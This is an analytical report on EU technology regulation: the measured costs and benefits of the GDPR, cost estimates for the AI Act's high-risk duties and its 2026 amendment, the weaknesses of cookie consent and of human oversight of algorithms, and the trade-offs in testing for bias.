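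Janßen and colleagues considered Google's policy changes but thought they came too early or too late to explain the sudden exits. They also noted that apps asking for sensitive information were more likely to leave within a quarter (29.7% against 15.6%), and that developers had rarely updated the apps that left. But a purge of outdated and intrusive apps would produce the same patterns, so this evidence does not rule one out.

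The fall in new apps is harder to attribute to Google, because Janßen and colleagues found that the number of new apps also halved in Apple's store. They also report an October 2019 survey of 650 German developers, in which one in seven had withdrawn an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven had decided not to launch an app they had already developed. These answers make it likely that the GDPR drove some apps away, but they do not confirm that it drove away a third of apps.

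### Website vendors and cloud storage

Companies that shared less data after the GDPR were often doing what it required, so a drop in activity can be a benefit as well as a burden. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2022), in *Privacy & market concentration*, studied the vendors that supply websites with advertising, video hosting, visitor statistics and social-media buttons. These vendors often receive data that identify visitors. Throughout 2018, the researchers used software to repeatedly visit more than 27,000 popular websites as if from France and record which vendors each site contacted.

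A week after the GDPR took effect, the websites studied used 15% fewer vendors, so fewer companies received visitors' data. But the sites tended to keep the biggest vendors, especially Google and Facebook. Market concentration, a measure of how much a few companies dominate, rose by 17%.

Both changes had disappeared overall by the end of the year. But in advertising, the category that regulators examined most closely, sites still used 6% fewer vendors and concentration was still 6.3% higher. Websites may have overreacted at first, or relaxed when no fines came. European regulators did not fine this industry until the end of 2020. The rebound could also hide a lasting effect, because websites had been adding vendors for more than a decade and might have added even more without the GDPR. Johnson and colleagues had no clean control group, so they could not tell which explanation was right.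 They also measured market shares rather than prices, so they could not show that websites paid more.

Sites with a small share of EU users dropped more vendors than sites with a large share. Johnson and colleagues suspect this is because fines depend on worldwide revenue. A company that earns 2% of its revenue in the EU risks a fine of up to 4% of all its revenue, twice what it earns there in a year. That is out of proportion to its European business, even if the same maximum is reasonable for a company that earns most of its money in Europe.

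Demirer and colleagues had a clearer comparison group. They used a large cloud provider's records of how much data its customers stored and how much computing they bought. Their sample contained 37,304 companies that used data centres only in Europe or only in the United States. They compared European companies with American ones in the same industry that had used the cloud about as much before the GDPR. Two years after the GDPR took effect, the European companies stored 25.7% less data than the American ones and used 15.4% less computing.

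The researchers then estimated that data must have become 22.4% more expensive to make companies cut back this far. But companies in the sample spent much less on data than on computing, and little on either compared with wages and equipment. Total production costs therefore rose by only 0.62% for software companies, 0.16% for other services and 0.08% for manufacturers. Even so, the increase came to 18.1 billion euros a year across all EU companies in the industries studied. Larger companies faced smaller increases in the cost of data.

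These figures exclude multinationals, fixed costs, which probably burden small firms most, and any effect on innovation. The researchers also could not see what the data were, so they could not distinguish a company that deleted old, unneeded customer records from one that gave up a valuable dataset.

### What the privacy was worth

To judge whether the GDPR is heavy-handed, one also has to know what people gained from it. Janßen and colleagues made a rough attempt. Before the GDPR, an app asked on average for 1.42 permissions to use sensitive information such as contacts or location. Afterwards it asked for 1.32. Earlier studies had suggested that each permission costs a user between $0.25 and $2.50 a year in lost privacy, and people reportedly use about 45 apps. The gain per user is therefore between

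45 × 0.10 × $0.25 ≈ $1.13

and

45 × 0.10 × $2.50 = $11.25

a year. The researchers set this against a loss of $28.74 per user from the missing apps and concluded that the loss was clearly larger.

The gap is less certain than it looks. Janßen and colleagues say they do not rely heavily on the dollar value of the loss, because they had no good way to estimate how users respond to prices. If the loss of consumer surplus is 17.5% rather than 32%, the same arithmetic gives about $16 per user, not far above the top estimate for privacy. Counting permissions also misses much of what the GDPR regulates, such as whether a company secures the data, sells them or deletes them on request.

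The French data protection authority, CNIL, notes in *Cybersecurity* (2025) that economists have mostly studied the GDPR's costs and paid little attention to its benefits. It examined one benefit of the duty to tell people about serious data breaches. A company can avoid embarrassment by hiding a breach, but its customers then cannot protect themselves from criminals who have their data. Economists had found that such notifications reduce identity theft by 2.5% to 6.1%. From this and the cost of identity theft in France, CNIL calculated that the GDPR had prevented losses of 585 million to 1.4 billion euros across the EU since 2018. It estimated that 82% of the savings went to companies, partly because victims of identity theft lose trust in online shopping.

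CNIL enforces the GDPR, so it has an interest in finding that the law works. But its estimate covers only one duty and one crime, so comparing it with the 18.1 billion euros a year that Demirer and colleagues attribute to the whole law would be misleading. Some of the benefit also has no obvious price, such as when an employer does not learn about an applicant's illness. The studies give fairly strong evidence that the GDPR placed a heavier burden on young and small companies, but they do not show that this burden exceeds the value of the privacy gained.

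### What the AI Act may cost

The costs of the AI Act's high-risk duties are still only forecasts, since the duties do not apply until December 2027. When the European Commission proposed the Act in 2021, it estimated that meeting the requirements would cost a provider 6,000 to 7,000 euros for an average high-risk system worth about 170,000 euros. Checking compliance would add 3,000 to 7,500 euros, bringing the total to between 5% and 9% of the system's value.

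The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, published a much higher figure of up to 400,000 euros for a small business with one high-risk product. According to ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021), the figures differ because the think tank's analyst, Ben Mueller, included the cost of a quality management system, the written procedures that the Act requires from providers of high-risk systems. Commission staff left it out because they believed that most companies making AI systems already had one, and that including it would be "misleading".

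CEPS (2021), the research institute whose study Mueller had used, also objected. It had estimated that an entirely new quality management system would cost 193,000 to 330,000 euros to set up and 71,400 euros a year to maintain. (The 400,000 figure is presumably the top estimate plus one year's maintenance, which comes to 401,400 euros.) CEPS agreed that these costs matter for small firms, but stressed that a company pays them in full only if it has no such system, and that it can use the same system for later products.

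The table combines the estimates from the Commission and CEPS for a provider's first year with one high-risk system.

| Provider's situation | Cost in the first year | Share of €1 million revenue | Share of €1 billion revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Already has a quality management system | €9,000–14,500 | 0.9–1.5% | about 0.001% |
| Has to create one | €273,400–415,900 | 27–42% | 0.03–0.04% |

A maker of medical devices will normally be in the first row, because other EU laws already require it to have a quality management system. A start-up that sells a CV-ranking tool may well be in the second. The start-up would probably spend less than the table shows, since the Act lets providers scale their procedures to their size, but the cost could still keep it out of the market.

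The total burden also depends on how many AI systems are high-risk. In *Request to review the Impact Assessment of the AI Act*, Voss (2022), a member of the European Parliament, disputed the Commission's assumption that only 10% would be. Voss thought the draft defined high-risk too broadly for the share to be that low, and asked Parliament to commission a substitute assessment. If the share were 20%, the total cost would double with no change in the cost per system. However, the final Act exempts listed uses that pose no significant risk, which the 2021 draft did not. This should reduce the share, so estimates based on the draft may be too high.

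More recent figures are prices and lobbying claims rather than measurements. BSI (2025), a certification company, charges 2,390 euros a day to assess a quality management system under the Act, or about 12,000 euros for a five-day assessment. Vendors of hiring tools do not need an outside assessment because they can assess themselves. Industry groups also cite an initial cost of 319,000 euros per provider. Wondrasek (2026), in *What EU AI Act Compliance Actually Costs an SMB*, traces this figure to a joint industry statement, where it is attributed to the Commission's impact assessment, and notes that it does not apply to most small software companies. The figure falls within CEPS's range for a new quality management system, so it probably applies to providers that have to create one.

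### Whether the AI Act overregulates

Mario Draghi, a former Italian prime minister and head of the European Central Bank, gave the charge of overregulation much of its political weight. His 2024 report on European competitiveness counted around 100 EU laws on technology and more than 270 regulators active in digital networks. Each law may look reasonable alone, but together they can be more than any small company can manage. According to The Regulatory Review's *Pauses Will Not Fix the European Union’s AI Act* (2025), Draghi later called for a pause on the AI Act because he feared that the EU was moving too fast to understand the drawbacks of its rules.

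The EU postponed the AI Act's high-risk duties in 2026, but some critics think the delay did not address the underlying problem. The legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo, in Verfassungsblog's *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026), calls the changes more cosmetic than real. The Act still relies on standards that have to serve fields as different as healthcare, policing and education, and a standard that works in one may mean almost nothing in another. A start-up that does not know which assessments it needs may be just as unsure when the new deadline arrives. In Raposo's view, this uncertainty favours companies with enough lawyers, money and time to deal with it. Raposo does praise the 2026 ban on AI systems for making sexual images of people without their consent, because it addresses a specific, demonstrable problem.

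This argument is more convincing about the burden of unclear rules than about whether the duties themselves are out of proportion to the harm they prevent. Money that a company spends on working out what a rule means protects nobody. But Raposo does not estimate how much harm the high-risk duties would prevent, and without an estimate it is hard to say that they would be excessive once companies understood them.

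Other critics think the Act is too rigid. The Regulatory Review's article argues that postponing a rigid law does not repair it, and that the EU needs a way to track the law's good and bad effects and adjust it. Network Law Review's *The Future-Proof Fantasy of AI Regulation* blames the Act's structure. The Commission can change some annexes alone, but changing the definition of an AI system takes a full legislative procedure, which can last years. The 2026 amendment took less than eight months. According to Cooley, the Commission proposed it on 19 November 2025 and the EU adopted the final text on 29 June 2026. Lawmakers can therefore revise the Act quickly when they agree, although this amendment mostly postponed requirements.

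Some want to go further than a revision. The think tank ECIPE recommends halting implementation and writing a better law, "if one is needed at all". It sees faults in the Act's basic legal concepts and doubts that a law about one constantly changing technology is a good way to protect rights. Silicon Continent's *Why is the AI Act so hard to kill?* predicts that the Act and the GDPR together will make Europe miss the transformation that AI brings. Its examples include self-driving cars, which it credits with cutting the risk of accidents, deaths and injuries by 91%. If a rule delayed such cars, the deaths they would have prevented would be part of its burden. But the AI Act leaves most vehicle safety to separate laws, so the example does not show that the Act is responsible for any delay.

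Gabriele Mazzini, the main author of the Commission's draft, has also turned critical. In a 2025 newspaper interview quoted by Silicon Continent, he said alarmism and time pressure had prevented solid laws. Lawmakers added the rules on general-purpose models late, after ChatGPT became popular, and some readers take this as proof that the EU regulated the technology before understanding it.

The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for AI safety, interprets the same history differently. In an article for Tech Policy Press, it says that it and other groups warned in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT appeared, that the draft regulated AI by its use and did not address models that can serve thousands of uses at once. In its account, lawmakers had the information they needed but did not act on it until the issue became politically unavoidable. This weakens the claim that nobody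 could have written sensible rules so early. It also shows that a law can have a large gap from the start, which supports the case for making laws easy to amend.

Defenders can also point out that most AI systems, such as spam filters, fall outside the Act's high-risk category, so the expensive duties apply only where lawmakers expect serious harm. Some officials responsible for the Act accept part of the criticism. CEPA, a think tank, quotes Lucilla Sioli, the head of the EU's AI Office, as insisting in 2025 that the duties due that August would apply on time. But Sioli also said that officials were preparing simplifications so that later deadlines would not overwhelm companies, especially smaller ones, with bureaucracy. Spain's digital minister, Óscar López Águeda, likewise supported streamlining but not a full rollback.

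### The relief for smaller firms

The 2026 amendment introduced the simplifications. It extends many of the Act's concessions for small and medium-sized companies (those with fewer than 250 employees) to "small mid-caps", which Orrick defines as larger companies with fewer than 750 employees and either annual turnover of up to 150 million euros or a balance sheet of up to 129 million euros.

Small mid-caps can now use simplified templates for their technical documentation, and the outside bodies that assess some high-risk systems must accept those templates. Authorities must also expect less elaborate quality management from small mid-caps than from large corporations. This second change could matter most, because the quality management system accounts for much of the estimated cost.

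The amendment also gives small mid-caps priority access to the regulatory sandboxes for testing AI. Raposo doubts that many will volunteer. A company that follows the agreed plan in good faith is safe from administrative fines, but it remains liable for any harm it causes and gets no tax relief or similar reward for letting a regulator watch it closely.

The last concession lowers the maximum fine. Under the ordinary ceiling, a small mid-cap with a turnover of 100 million euros that neglects its high-risk duties would risk a fine of 15 million euros. Now the lower of the Act's two limits applies, which is 3% of turnover, or 3 million euros. This protects the company from a penalty that could ruin it, but also gives it less reason to comply. If the chance of the maximum fine were 2% a year, the expected penalty would fall from 300,000 to 60,000 euros a year.

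Other changes narrow the scope of the high-risk duties for companies of any size. The amendment clarifies that software which only assists users, improves performance or adds convenience is not a "safety component" of a regulated product, unless its failure would endanger people's health or safety. Orrick says machinery makers also now have fewer obligations under the AI Act, because a separate EU regulation already covers their products.

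Narrowing the scope in this way adjusts the law's burden to the risk, but the relief for smaller firms depends on their size. A vendor with ten employees can rank applicants for hundreds of employers, and a cashier its tool wrongly rejects loses the same wages as one rejected by a large vendor's tool. Simplified documentation makes the law more proportionate for that vendor only if the documentation would still reveal a biased tool.

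## Misdirected rules: when the duty falls on the wrong thing

Suppose a law requires employers to state in every job advertisement that software will screen the applications. The duty is clear, the statement costs almost nothing to add, and an inspector can check compliance by reading the advertisement. Even if every employer complies, a tool that wrongly rejects qualified women will continue to do so.

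A misdirected rule binds the wrong actor, measures the wrong thing or prescribes a remedy that does not reduce the harm. One way to recognise such a rule is to imagine that every company obeys it and ask how much of the harm would remain. If most of it would remain, simpler paperwork and larger fines will not help, because noncompliance is not the main cause of the harm.

Lawmakers sometimes place a duty on the wrong actor. Critics say New York City did this by making employers, rather than software vendors, responsible for bias audits of hiring tools. European law contains other kinds of mistakes, but companies have also broken some of those rules, so it can be hard to tell whether a rule failed because it was a bad remedy or because companies didn't comply properly.

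### Consent notices

EU privacy law relies heavily on people to protect themselves. Under the ePrivacy Directive, an older law that works alongside the GDPR, a website needs a visitor's consent to store or read anything on their device unless the service strictly needs it. This covers advertising cookies, small files that let companies recognise the same person on different sites. The GDPR adds that consent must be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous. Because people can refuse, companies in theory have to use data in ways people accept. This works only if visitors notice the question, understand it and answer as they wish, and if the site respects the answer.

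*Dark Patterns after the GDPR* (Nouwens et al., 2020) examined consent notices in September 2019 on 680 of the 10,000 most popular websites in the UK, all of which used one of the five leading brands of consent software. Only 11.8% of the sites met all three of the study's minimum conditions: visitors had to consent by a clear action, refusing everything had to be as easy as accepting everything, and optional boxes could not be ticked in advance. Half had no "reject all" button, and about a third treated actions such as scrolling or simply visiting the site as consent. Sites that listed the companies receiving data named a median of 315.

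Nouwens and colleagues then tested how much the design of consent notices affected consent. They gave 40 US residents a browser extension that showed each of them eight designs, four times each, during their normal browsing. Removing "reject all" from the first page raised the consent rate by 22 to 23 percentage points, while adding more detailed choices to that page lowered it by 8 to 20 points. In only 17 of 1,280 answers did a participant agree to a particular selection of purposes or companies, which is what the GDPR means by "specific" consent. The sample was small and mostly students, but everyone saw every design, so differences between people cannot explain the result.

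*(Un)informed Consent* (Utz et al., 2019), a larger experiment, recorded how 82,890 visitors to a German shopping website responded to various cookie notices. One notice had a checkbox for each category of cookies, such as analytics and marketing. Some visitors saw every box ticked, while others saw the optional boxes empty. The researchers compared the results with records from Cookiebot, a consent software company, covering about 2,000 websites.

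| Share of answers that accepted everything | Optional boxes empty | All boxes ticked |
|---|---|---|
| German shopping website | 0.16% of 1,239 | 83.55% of 1,380 |
| Cookiebot's customers | 5.59% of 1.1 million | 98.84% of 2.0 million |

These figures leave out the many visitors who ignored the notice. Most of those who answered seem to have submitted whatever the site had preselected. A high consent rate is therefore weak evidence that visitors want the tracking.

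Pre-ticked boxes are illegal, so their effects could reflect websites' disobedience rather than a flaw in the consent requirement. *Designing Consent* (Farronato, Fradkin and Lin, 2025) provides a better test because it included a neutral banner that displayed every option equally. The study recruited US internet users and replaced the banners on the sites they visited over a week. With the neutral banner, users accepted all cookies in 61% of their choices during ordinary browsing. Hiding the "reject" option reduced refusals by 9.4%, while changing the order or colour of the buttons had little effect.

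People can evidently make a choice when a banner is honest, and more than half of the time they accept. But many closed the banner without choosing, and 52.2% of participants believed this meant rejecting cookies, when most American websites treat it as acceptance. The choices also took time. Participants visited 53 different sites a week and spent an average of 7.34 seconds on each neutral banner, so a banner on every site would take

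53 × 7.34 seconds ≈ 6.5 minutes

a week. At the average American hourly wage of $36, that is worth about $4.

Farronato and colleagues estimated that the best possible banner would leave each user $0.60 a week better off than under current American practice. Letting people choose once, in their browser, would be worth another $3.70 a week, even if everyone understood the banners. These estimates depend on how people's time is valued, and they leave out harm that one person's data can do to others. But they suggest that banners would be a poor remedy even if every website obeyed the law, because people would still have to answer nearly the same question dozens of times a week.

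Refusing may not stop the tracking either. *A Large-Scale Evaluation of Cookie Notice Privacy and Accessibility* (2026) cites an earlier study of 97,000 EU websites, which found that 65.4% of those with a "reject" option still placed advertising or analytics cookies after a refusal. Singh, Jin and Kim (2026) report a lower rate in *When the Abyss Looks Back*. They visited popular websites in 2025, including 838 EU sites with cookie notices. Of these, 23% continued to set cookies after a refusal, and 44% set cookies before the user made any choice. Some of the cookies set before a choice may have been necessary ones, which need no consent.

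The software used by Singh and colleagues may also have missed some manipulation. It detected no highlighted "accept" buttons, whereas a study cited in *Senseful Consense* (2026) found visual nudging towards acceptance on 86% of leading German websites that offered a "reject" option. Websites that set advertising cookies after a visitor refuses them are clearly breaking the rules, so better enforcement could reduce the practice. But the remedy depends on the visitor, who usually has no way of noticing the violation.

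Research on manipulative notices has influenced the EU's Digital Services Act, which restricts such designs, but according to *Mapping the Empirical Evidence of the GDPR (In-)Effectiveness* (2023) it had not led to reform of the GDPR itself. The Commission's proposed Digital Omnibus went further. Its Article 88b would let people express their choice through a browser signal. The member states deleted this article from their draft on 18 June 2026, according to *19 groups ask EU to re-insert the cookie banner fix* (Rijo, 2026). Nineteen groups want it restored, and Parliament has not yet settled its position. Cornelißen expects the member states' version to produce fewer banners but no duty on browsers. That version therefore omits the kind of change that brought the largest gain in the American estimates.

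Consent would be an equally weak protection against a biased hiring tool, because the tool is no fairer even when applicants agree gladly. Article 22 of the GDPR allows a company to make fully automated decisions about people who explicitly consent, but an applicant who needs the job can hardly refuse, so the consent might not count as freely given.

### A human in charge of the machine

Lawmakers can instead ask someone inside the organisation to watch over the software, expecting this person to catch its errors and biases and make exceptions for unusual cases. Ben Green, a researcher on government algorithms, examined policies of this kind. Some prohibit decisions by software alone, some require that officials remain free to override it, and others require human involvement to be "meaningful".

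In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2021) argues that most of the evidence suggests people cannot reliably oversee algorithms, and that lawmakers create a false sense of security by assuming otherwise. An agency may adopt faulty software because an official will check its output, and when an error gets through, the official can take the blame instead of the vendor or the policymakers who chose the system.

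Experiments have shown how oversight fails. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick gave some participants in a simulated flight task a very reliable but imperfect computer aid. These participants monitored the instruments less well than those without the aid. They missed events that the aid had not flagged and followed its wrong advice even when accurate instruments contradicted it.

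*Disparate Interactions* (Green and Chen, 2019) found a similar problem with risk scores. People recruited online predicted how likely criminal defendants were to miss court or be arrested again before trial. Participants who saw the software's score still made worse predictions than the software alone, and they judged its accuracy poorly. Seeing the score also raised their predictions for black defendants and lowered them for white ones, so human involvement added bias.

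Most of those participants had no experience of the decision, and professionals may do better. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) studied workers who screened calls to an American child-protection hotline with the help of a risk score. A technical fault sometimes made the tool display a wrong score, and the workers were less likely to follow the score in those cases, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval. Their own information about each call probably helped. Recruiters are in a similar position only if they read the whole CV, not just a score.

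Even a reviewer who catches some errors can make the overall result worse. Suppose a hiring tool makes 1,000 recommendations, of which 50 are wrong. The reviewer corrects 20% of the wrong ones but mistakenly overturns 2% of the right ones. That removes 10 errors and adds 19, so the total rises from 50 to 59. If *e* is the tool's error rate, *h* the share of its errors that the reviewer corrects and *f* the share of its correct recommendations that the reviewer spoils, review reduces the number of errors only when

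*e* × *h* > (1 − *e*) × *f*

If a tool's recommendations are wrong 5% of the time, a reviewer reduces the number of errors only if they are more than 19 times as likely to overturn a wrong recommendation as a right one. This becomes harder as the tool gets more accurate. Even if review doesn't reduce the number of errors, it may catch the most serious ones, and a rejected applicant may value the chance to put their case to a person.

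The AI Act's drafters knew about part of this problem. Article 14 refers to "automation bias", the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output, and requires providers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can stay aware of it. The Act is stricter about systems that identify people at a distance, such as those that compare faces on camera with a watch list. Two people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it, except in some police and border uses.

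But overseers who know about automation bias can still be subject to it. Article 14 sets no minimum share of errors that overseers must catch and does not expressly require anyone to measure that share. A provider could measure it by mixing known errors into a test set. Without such a test, a company might have good instructions, a trained recruiter and a working stop button and still not know whether its oversight helps.

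Green's criticism applies less strongly to the AI Act than to a policy that depends on oversight alone, because the Act also makes providers examine their data and test their systems. It applies more strongly to Article 22 of the GDPR, where a decision can fall outside the rule altogether if a person has real influence over the outcome. The company benefits from this exemption even if that person makes the decisions worse.

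### The limits of the high-risk list

The AI Act's strictest duties depend on what a system is for, not on how much harm it does. Outside regulated products, they apply only to the uses listed in Annex III. The table shows how this works for some common systems.

| System | High-risk? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Ranks job applicants by their personal traits | Yes | Annex III lists recruitment, and the system profiles people |
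| Converts CVs into a standard format | Usually not | It performs a narrow procedural task, so the provider can claim an exemption |
| Sets prices for life insurance | Yes | Annex III lists life and health insurance |
| Sets prices for car insurance | No | Annex III does not list it |
| Chooses posts for a social-media feed | Usually not | Annex III does not list general recommender systems |

As a result, a tool that ranks ten applicants for a job in a village shop is high-risk, but one that sets car insurance premiums for millions of drivers is not. Software that ranks prospective tenants for a private landlord is also not on the list unless it assesses their creditworthiness, even though being refused a home can hurt as much as being refused a job.

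Recommender systems, which choose the posts, videos or products that people see, are another large gap. *Fairness in Agreement With European Values* (Bringas Colmenarejo, Nannini and colleagues, 2022) describes research in which such systems over-represented male, white and young users, gave the top 20% of businesses 80% of the exposure, or favoured a marketplace's own products. A small seller ranked too low to be seen may lose most of its customers. Recommender systems were not among the draft AI Act's high-risk uses, and lawmakers did not add them as a group to the final text. The Digital Services Act does require the largest platforms to assess the risks of their recommender systems, and discrimination law and the GDPR apply whether or not a use is on the high-risk list. But the provider of a system outside the list has none of the AI Act's duties to examine data for bias, document the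 system and test it before release.

Article 6(3) makes the list less rigid, but only by letting systems out. A system for a listed use can escape the high-risk duties if it poses no significant risk and does one of the following:

- performs a narrow procedural task, such as sorting documents by type
- improves the result of work that a person has already finished, such as polishing the wording of a reference
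- looks for patterns or deviations in earlier decisions, without replacing or influencing those decisions unless a person properly reviews them
- prepares for an assessment, for example by translating an application before a recruiter reads it

The exemption never covers profiling, which the GDPR defines as automated processing that evaluates aspects of a person, such as their performance at work or reliability. It is unclear whether a tool that only checks applicants for a forklift licence counts as profiling, but an applicant whose licence it overlooks could still miss out on the job.

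The provider decides whether it qualifies for the exemption, and it has a financial reason to say yes. The exemption could save it an estimated 9,000 to 14,500 euros in the first year if it already has a quality management system, and far more if it does not. The 2026 amendment reduced the detail required in the EU database but kept the duties to register exempt systems and document the assessment. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026) calls registration "crucial for effective market surveillance and public accountability" in its recitals. National authorities can ask to see the assessment and can fine a provider that misclassified its system to avoid the high-risk duties, but they will not discover the mistake if they never ask.

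A list lets companies look up their obligations before they start building. A vendor of CV-ranking software knows it will need a risk management system and can budget for it. If the Act instead covered "any AI system that may cause serious harm", every company would have to predict its own system's effects. Careful companies might take on expensive duties unnecessarily, careless ones might declare their products harmless, and a court might not settle the matter until years later. An authority with few staff can also use the list to decide which companies to inspect first.

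This only works if someone keeps the list up to date. Article 7 lets the Commission add uses without a new law, but only if they are about as risky as those already listed and fall within the eight fields that Annex III covers. Car insurance or tenant screening might fit under essential private services, but general social-media recommendations would probably need new legislation. The list offers certainty about familiar risks such as biased hiring, but it can leave people exposed for years when a serious risk appears in a new field.

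### When privacy law prevents a bias test

Two sensible rules can also interfere with each other. Discrimination law protects ethnic minorities from unfair treatment, but Article 9 of the GDPR restricts the use of the data a company needs to check whether its hiring tool treats them unfairly.

Suppose 1,000 people apply for a job and the tool selects 300 for interview. Without data on ethnicity, the company knows only that it selected 30% of applicants. With that data, it might see the following:

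| Group | Applicants | Selected | Selection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 800 | 264 | 33% |
| Minority | 200 | 36 | 18% |

The minority's selection rate is 55% of the majority's. This gives the company good reason to investigate, though it does not prove unlawful discrimination, since the groups may differ in their qualifications. Deleting ethnicity from the tool's training data would not solve the problem, because the tool could still use postcodes, schools or languages that correlate with ethnicity. The company could guess each applicant's ethnicity from their name, but some guesses would be wrong, and the guesses would probably count as sensitive data too.

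Article 10(5) of the original AI Act addressed this conflict by allowing providers of high-risk systems, but no one else, to use sensitive data to test for bias. Yet deployers can introduce bias too, for instance if a supermarket chain sets a minimum score that excludes most minority applicants. Systems outside the high-risk category can also discriminate. Recital 9 of the amendment, published in the Official Journal of the European Union, gives the example of tools that assess applications for public permits or licences.

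Article 4a, which replaced Article 10(5) in 2026, closed both gaps. For the companies it newly covers, the suspected bias must be likely to affect people's health or safety, harm their fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination. The amendment relies on a GDPR exception for processing that serves a substantial public interest and has a basis in law. Lawmakers declared bias detection such an interest, and Article 4a supplies the legal basis. Article 4a already applies, so a provider can look for bias before its high-risk duties begin in December 2027.

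The company still has to comply with the rest of the GDPR and meet six conditions, which artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 4a* gives in full. Besides first considering other data, keeping sensitive data from other parties and deleting them afterwards, it must:

- limit their reuse and protect them with up-to-date security, including pseudonymisation, which means replacing names with codes
- control and document who has access
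- record why it needed sensitive data and why other data would not have been enough

The objection to this permission is that it may endanger the people it is meant to protect. To run the test, an employer may have to collect records of applicants' ethnicity, religion or health that it would not otherwise hold. Hackers could steal these records, or a manager could use them to discriminate deliberately. Extending the permission from providers of high-risk systems to any company that uses AI means this could happen in many more places.

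In a joint opinion on 20 January 2026, the EU's data protection authorities recommended that such processing remain strictly necessary, with a clearly limited scope and robust safeguards, according to the National Law Review. The Commission had proposed the weaker standard of "necessity". Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) reports that both Parliament and the member states raised it to "strict necessity", which is now the law. Even with this stricter test, the permission covers far more companies than before.

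The safeguards reduce the risk of misuse, but they also make independent audits and repeat tests harder. Article 4a bars other parties from receiving or otherwise accessing the sensitive data, which on a literal reading could prevent a company from sharing the data with an independent auditor. The company must also delete the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first. If it wants to check a year later whether the bias has returned, it may have to collect the data again.

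The wider permission does not require companies to test for bias, so a car insurer can choose not to. It may prefer not to know, because a test that revealed discrimination could help a customer sue.

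## Rules that are hard to implement, for companies and for authorities

A rule is hard to implement when companies cannot turn it into concrete work, or when authorities cannot check and enforce it. A rule can have one of these problems without the other. Suppose a law requires vendors of hiring software to delete rejected applicants' CVs after six months. Vendors know what to do, but an inspector can hardly confirm that no copy remains on a forgotten server. Now suppose the law instead requires "appropriate accuracy", and the authority tests each tool on a secret set of 1,000 CVs. The test takes an afternoon, but vendors don't know what score they need.

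Guidance would help vendors who do not know what accuracy score to aim for, but not an inspector looking for CVs that should have been deleted, who needs staff, technical skill and the right to search servers. Vague wording often makes a rule hard both to follow and to enforce, because an authority that fines a company for poor accuracy may have to convince a court of what good accuracy would have been.

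### Choosing a measure of bias

Article 10 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to examine their data for bias that could lead to discrimination, but it does not say which measure of bias to use. Engineers have to choose one before they run any test, and many have had no training in how to do so. Two of the measures, disparate impact and equal opportunity, can conflict, and making the tool more accurate does not always resolve the conflict.

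Suppose 100 people from group A and 100 from group B apply for jobs, and 50 from A and 20 from B are qualified. A perfect tool selects exactly those 70 people. It satisfies equal opportunity, but it selects 50% of A and 20% of B, so the impact ratio (one group's selection rate divided by the rate of the most-selected group) is 20/50, or 0.4. As a rule of thumb, American regulators treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination.

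The vendor can raise this ratio only by adding errors. If the tool selects the same number *k* from each group, with *k* anywhere between 20 and 50, it rejects 50 − *k* qualified people in A and accepts *k* − 20 unqualified people in B. The number of errors is

(50 − *k*) + (*k* − 20) = 30

whatever *k* is. The vendor can only decide who bears them.

| Selected from A | Selected from B | Impact ratio | Qualified people rejected | Unqualified people selected |
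|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 20 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| 50 | 40 | 0.8 | 0 | 20 |
| 50 | 50 | 1 | 0 | 30 |
| 35 | 35 | 1 | 15 | 15 |
| 20 | 20 | 1 | 30 | 0 |

Real tools make mistakes, and then further measures of fairness conflict. An employer may want a recommendation to be equally reliable for both groups. Suppose the tool selects 80% of the qualified applicants in each group, and 80% of the people it selects in each group are qualified. In group A it selects 40 of the 50 qualified applicants and 10 of the 50 unqualified ones, so an unqualified applicant has a 20% chance of being selected. In group B it selects 16 of the 20 qualified applicants and 4 of the 80 unqualified ones, so the chance is only 5%.

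No amount of tuning removes this gap while the other two figures stay equal. Let *p* be the share of a group that is qualified, *t* the share of qualified people the tool finds, and *v* the share of selected people who are qualified. The share of unqualified people who get through is then

*p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − *v*)/*v* × *t*

If *t* and *v* are the same for both groups but *p* differs, the result has to differ too, unless the tool never selects an unqualified person.

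EU discrimination law does not specify a measure either. A practice that puts one group at a particular disadvantage is lawful if the employer can justify it as an appropriate and necessary way to reach a legitimate aim, and courts judge that case by case. The vendor of the perfect tool could probably defend its ratio of 0.4 if "qualified" means able to do the job. If it means five years of unbroken employment, the definition works against women who took time off to raise children. An engineer can calculate the ratio in a minute, but that does not settle the legal question of whether the definition is justified.

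### Why the standards came late

Harmonised standards are supposed to save each company from working out for itself how to comply. A small vendor without a legal department could follow the standard, keep the records it requires, and rely on the presumption that its tool complies.

The Commission asks CEN and CENELEC, two private associations of national standards bodies, to write these standards. In 2021 they set up a joint committee on AI, called JTC 21. Organisations from more than 20 countries take part, according to a presentation on the website of the Council of the EU. The committee drafts a text, consults the public, works through the comments and submits the result to a vote of the national bodies. The Commission then reviews the standard and, if satisfied, publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal, as it told the European Ombudsman during an inquiry into how open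 and inclusive the work on AI standards was. A company gets the presumption of compliance only after that reference is published.

The Commission made its request in May 2023 and set a deadline of April 2025. The European Parliament notes that CEN and CENELEC missed this deadline and then a second one in August 2025.

Part of the reason is probably that the committee started work before the law was final. The EU published the AI Act only in July 2024, more than a year after the request. The committee also could not just copy existing texts, because international standards for AI risk mostly help a company protect its own interests, whereas the AI Act is about harm to other people. *AI Risk Management*, from the German standards body DIN, describes a draft risk standard that explicitly excludes risks to organisations themselves. According to the European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation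 Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2024), JTC 21 declined to develop its standards on risk management and trustworthiness jointly with the international bodies ISO and IEC because of the "specificities of the European context". The decision was reasonable given what the Act protects, but it left the committee with more to write.

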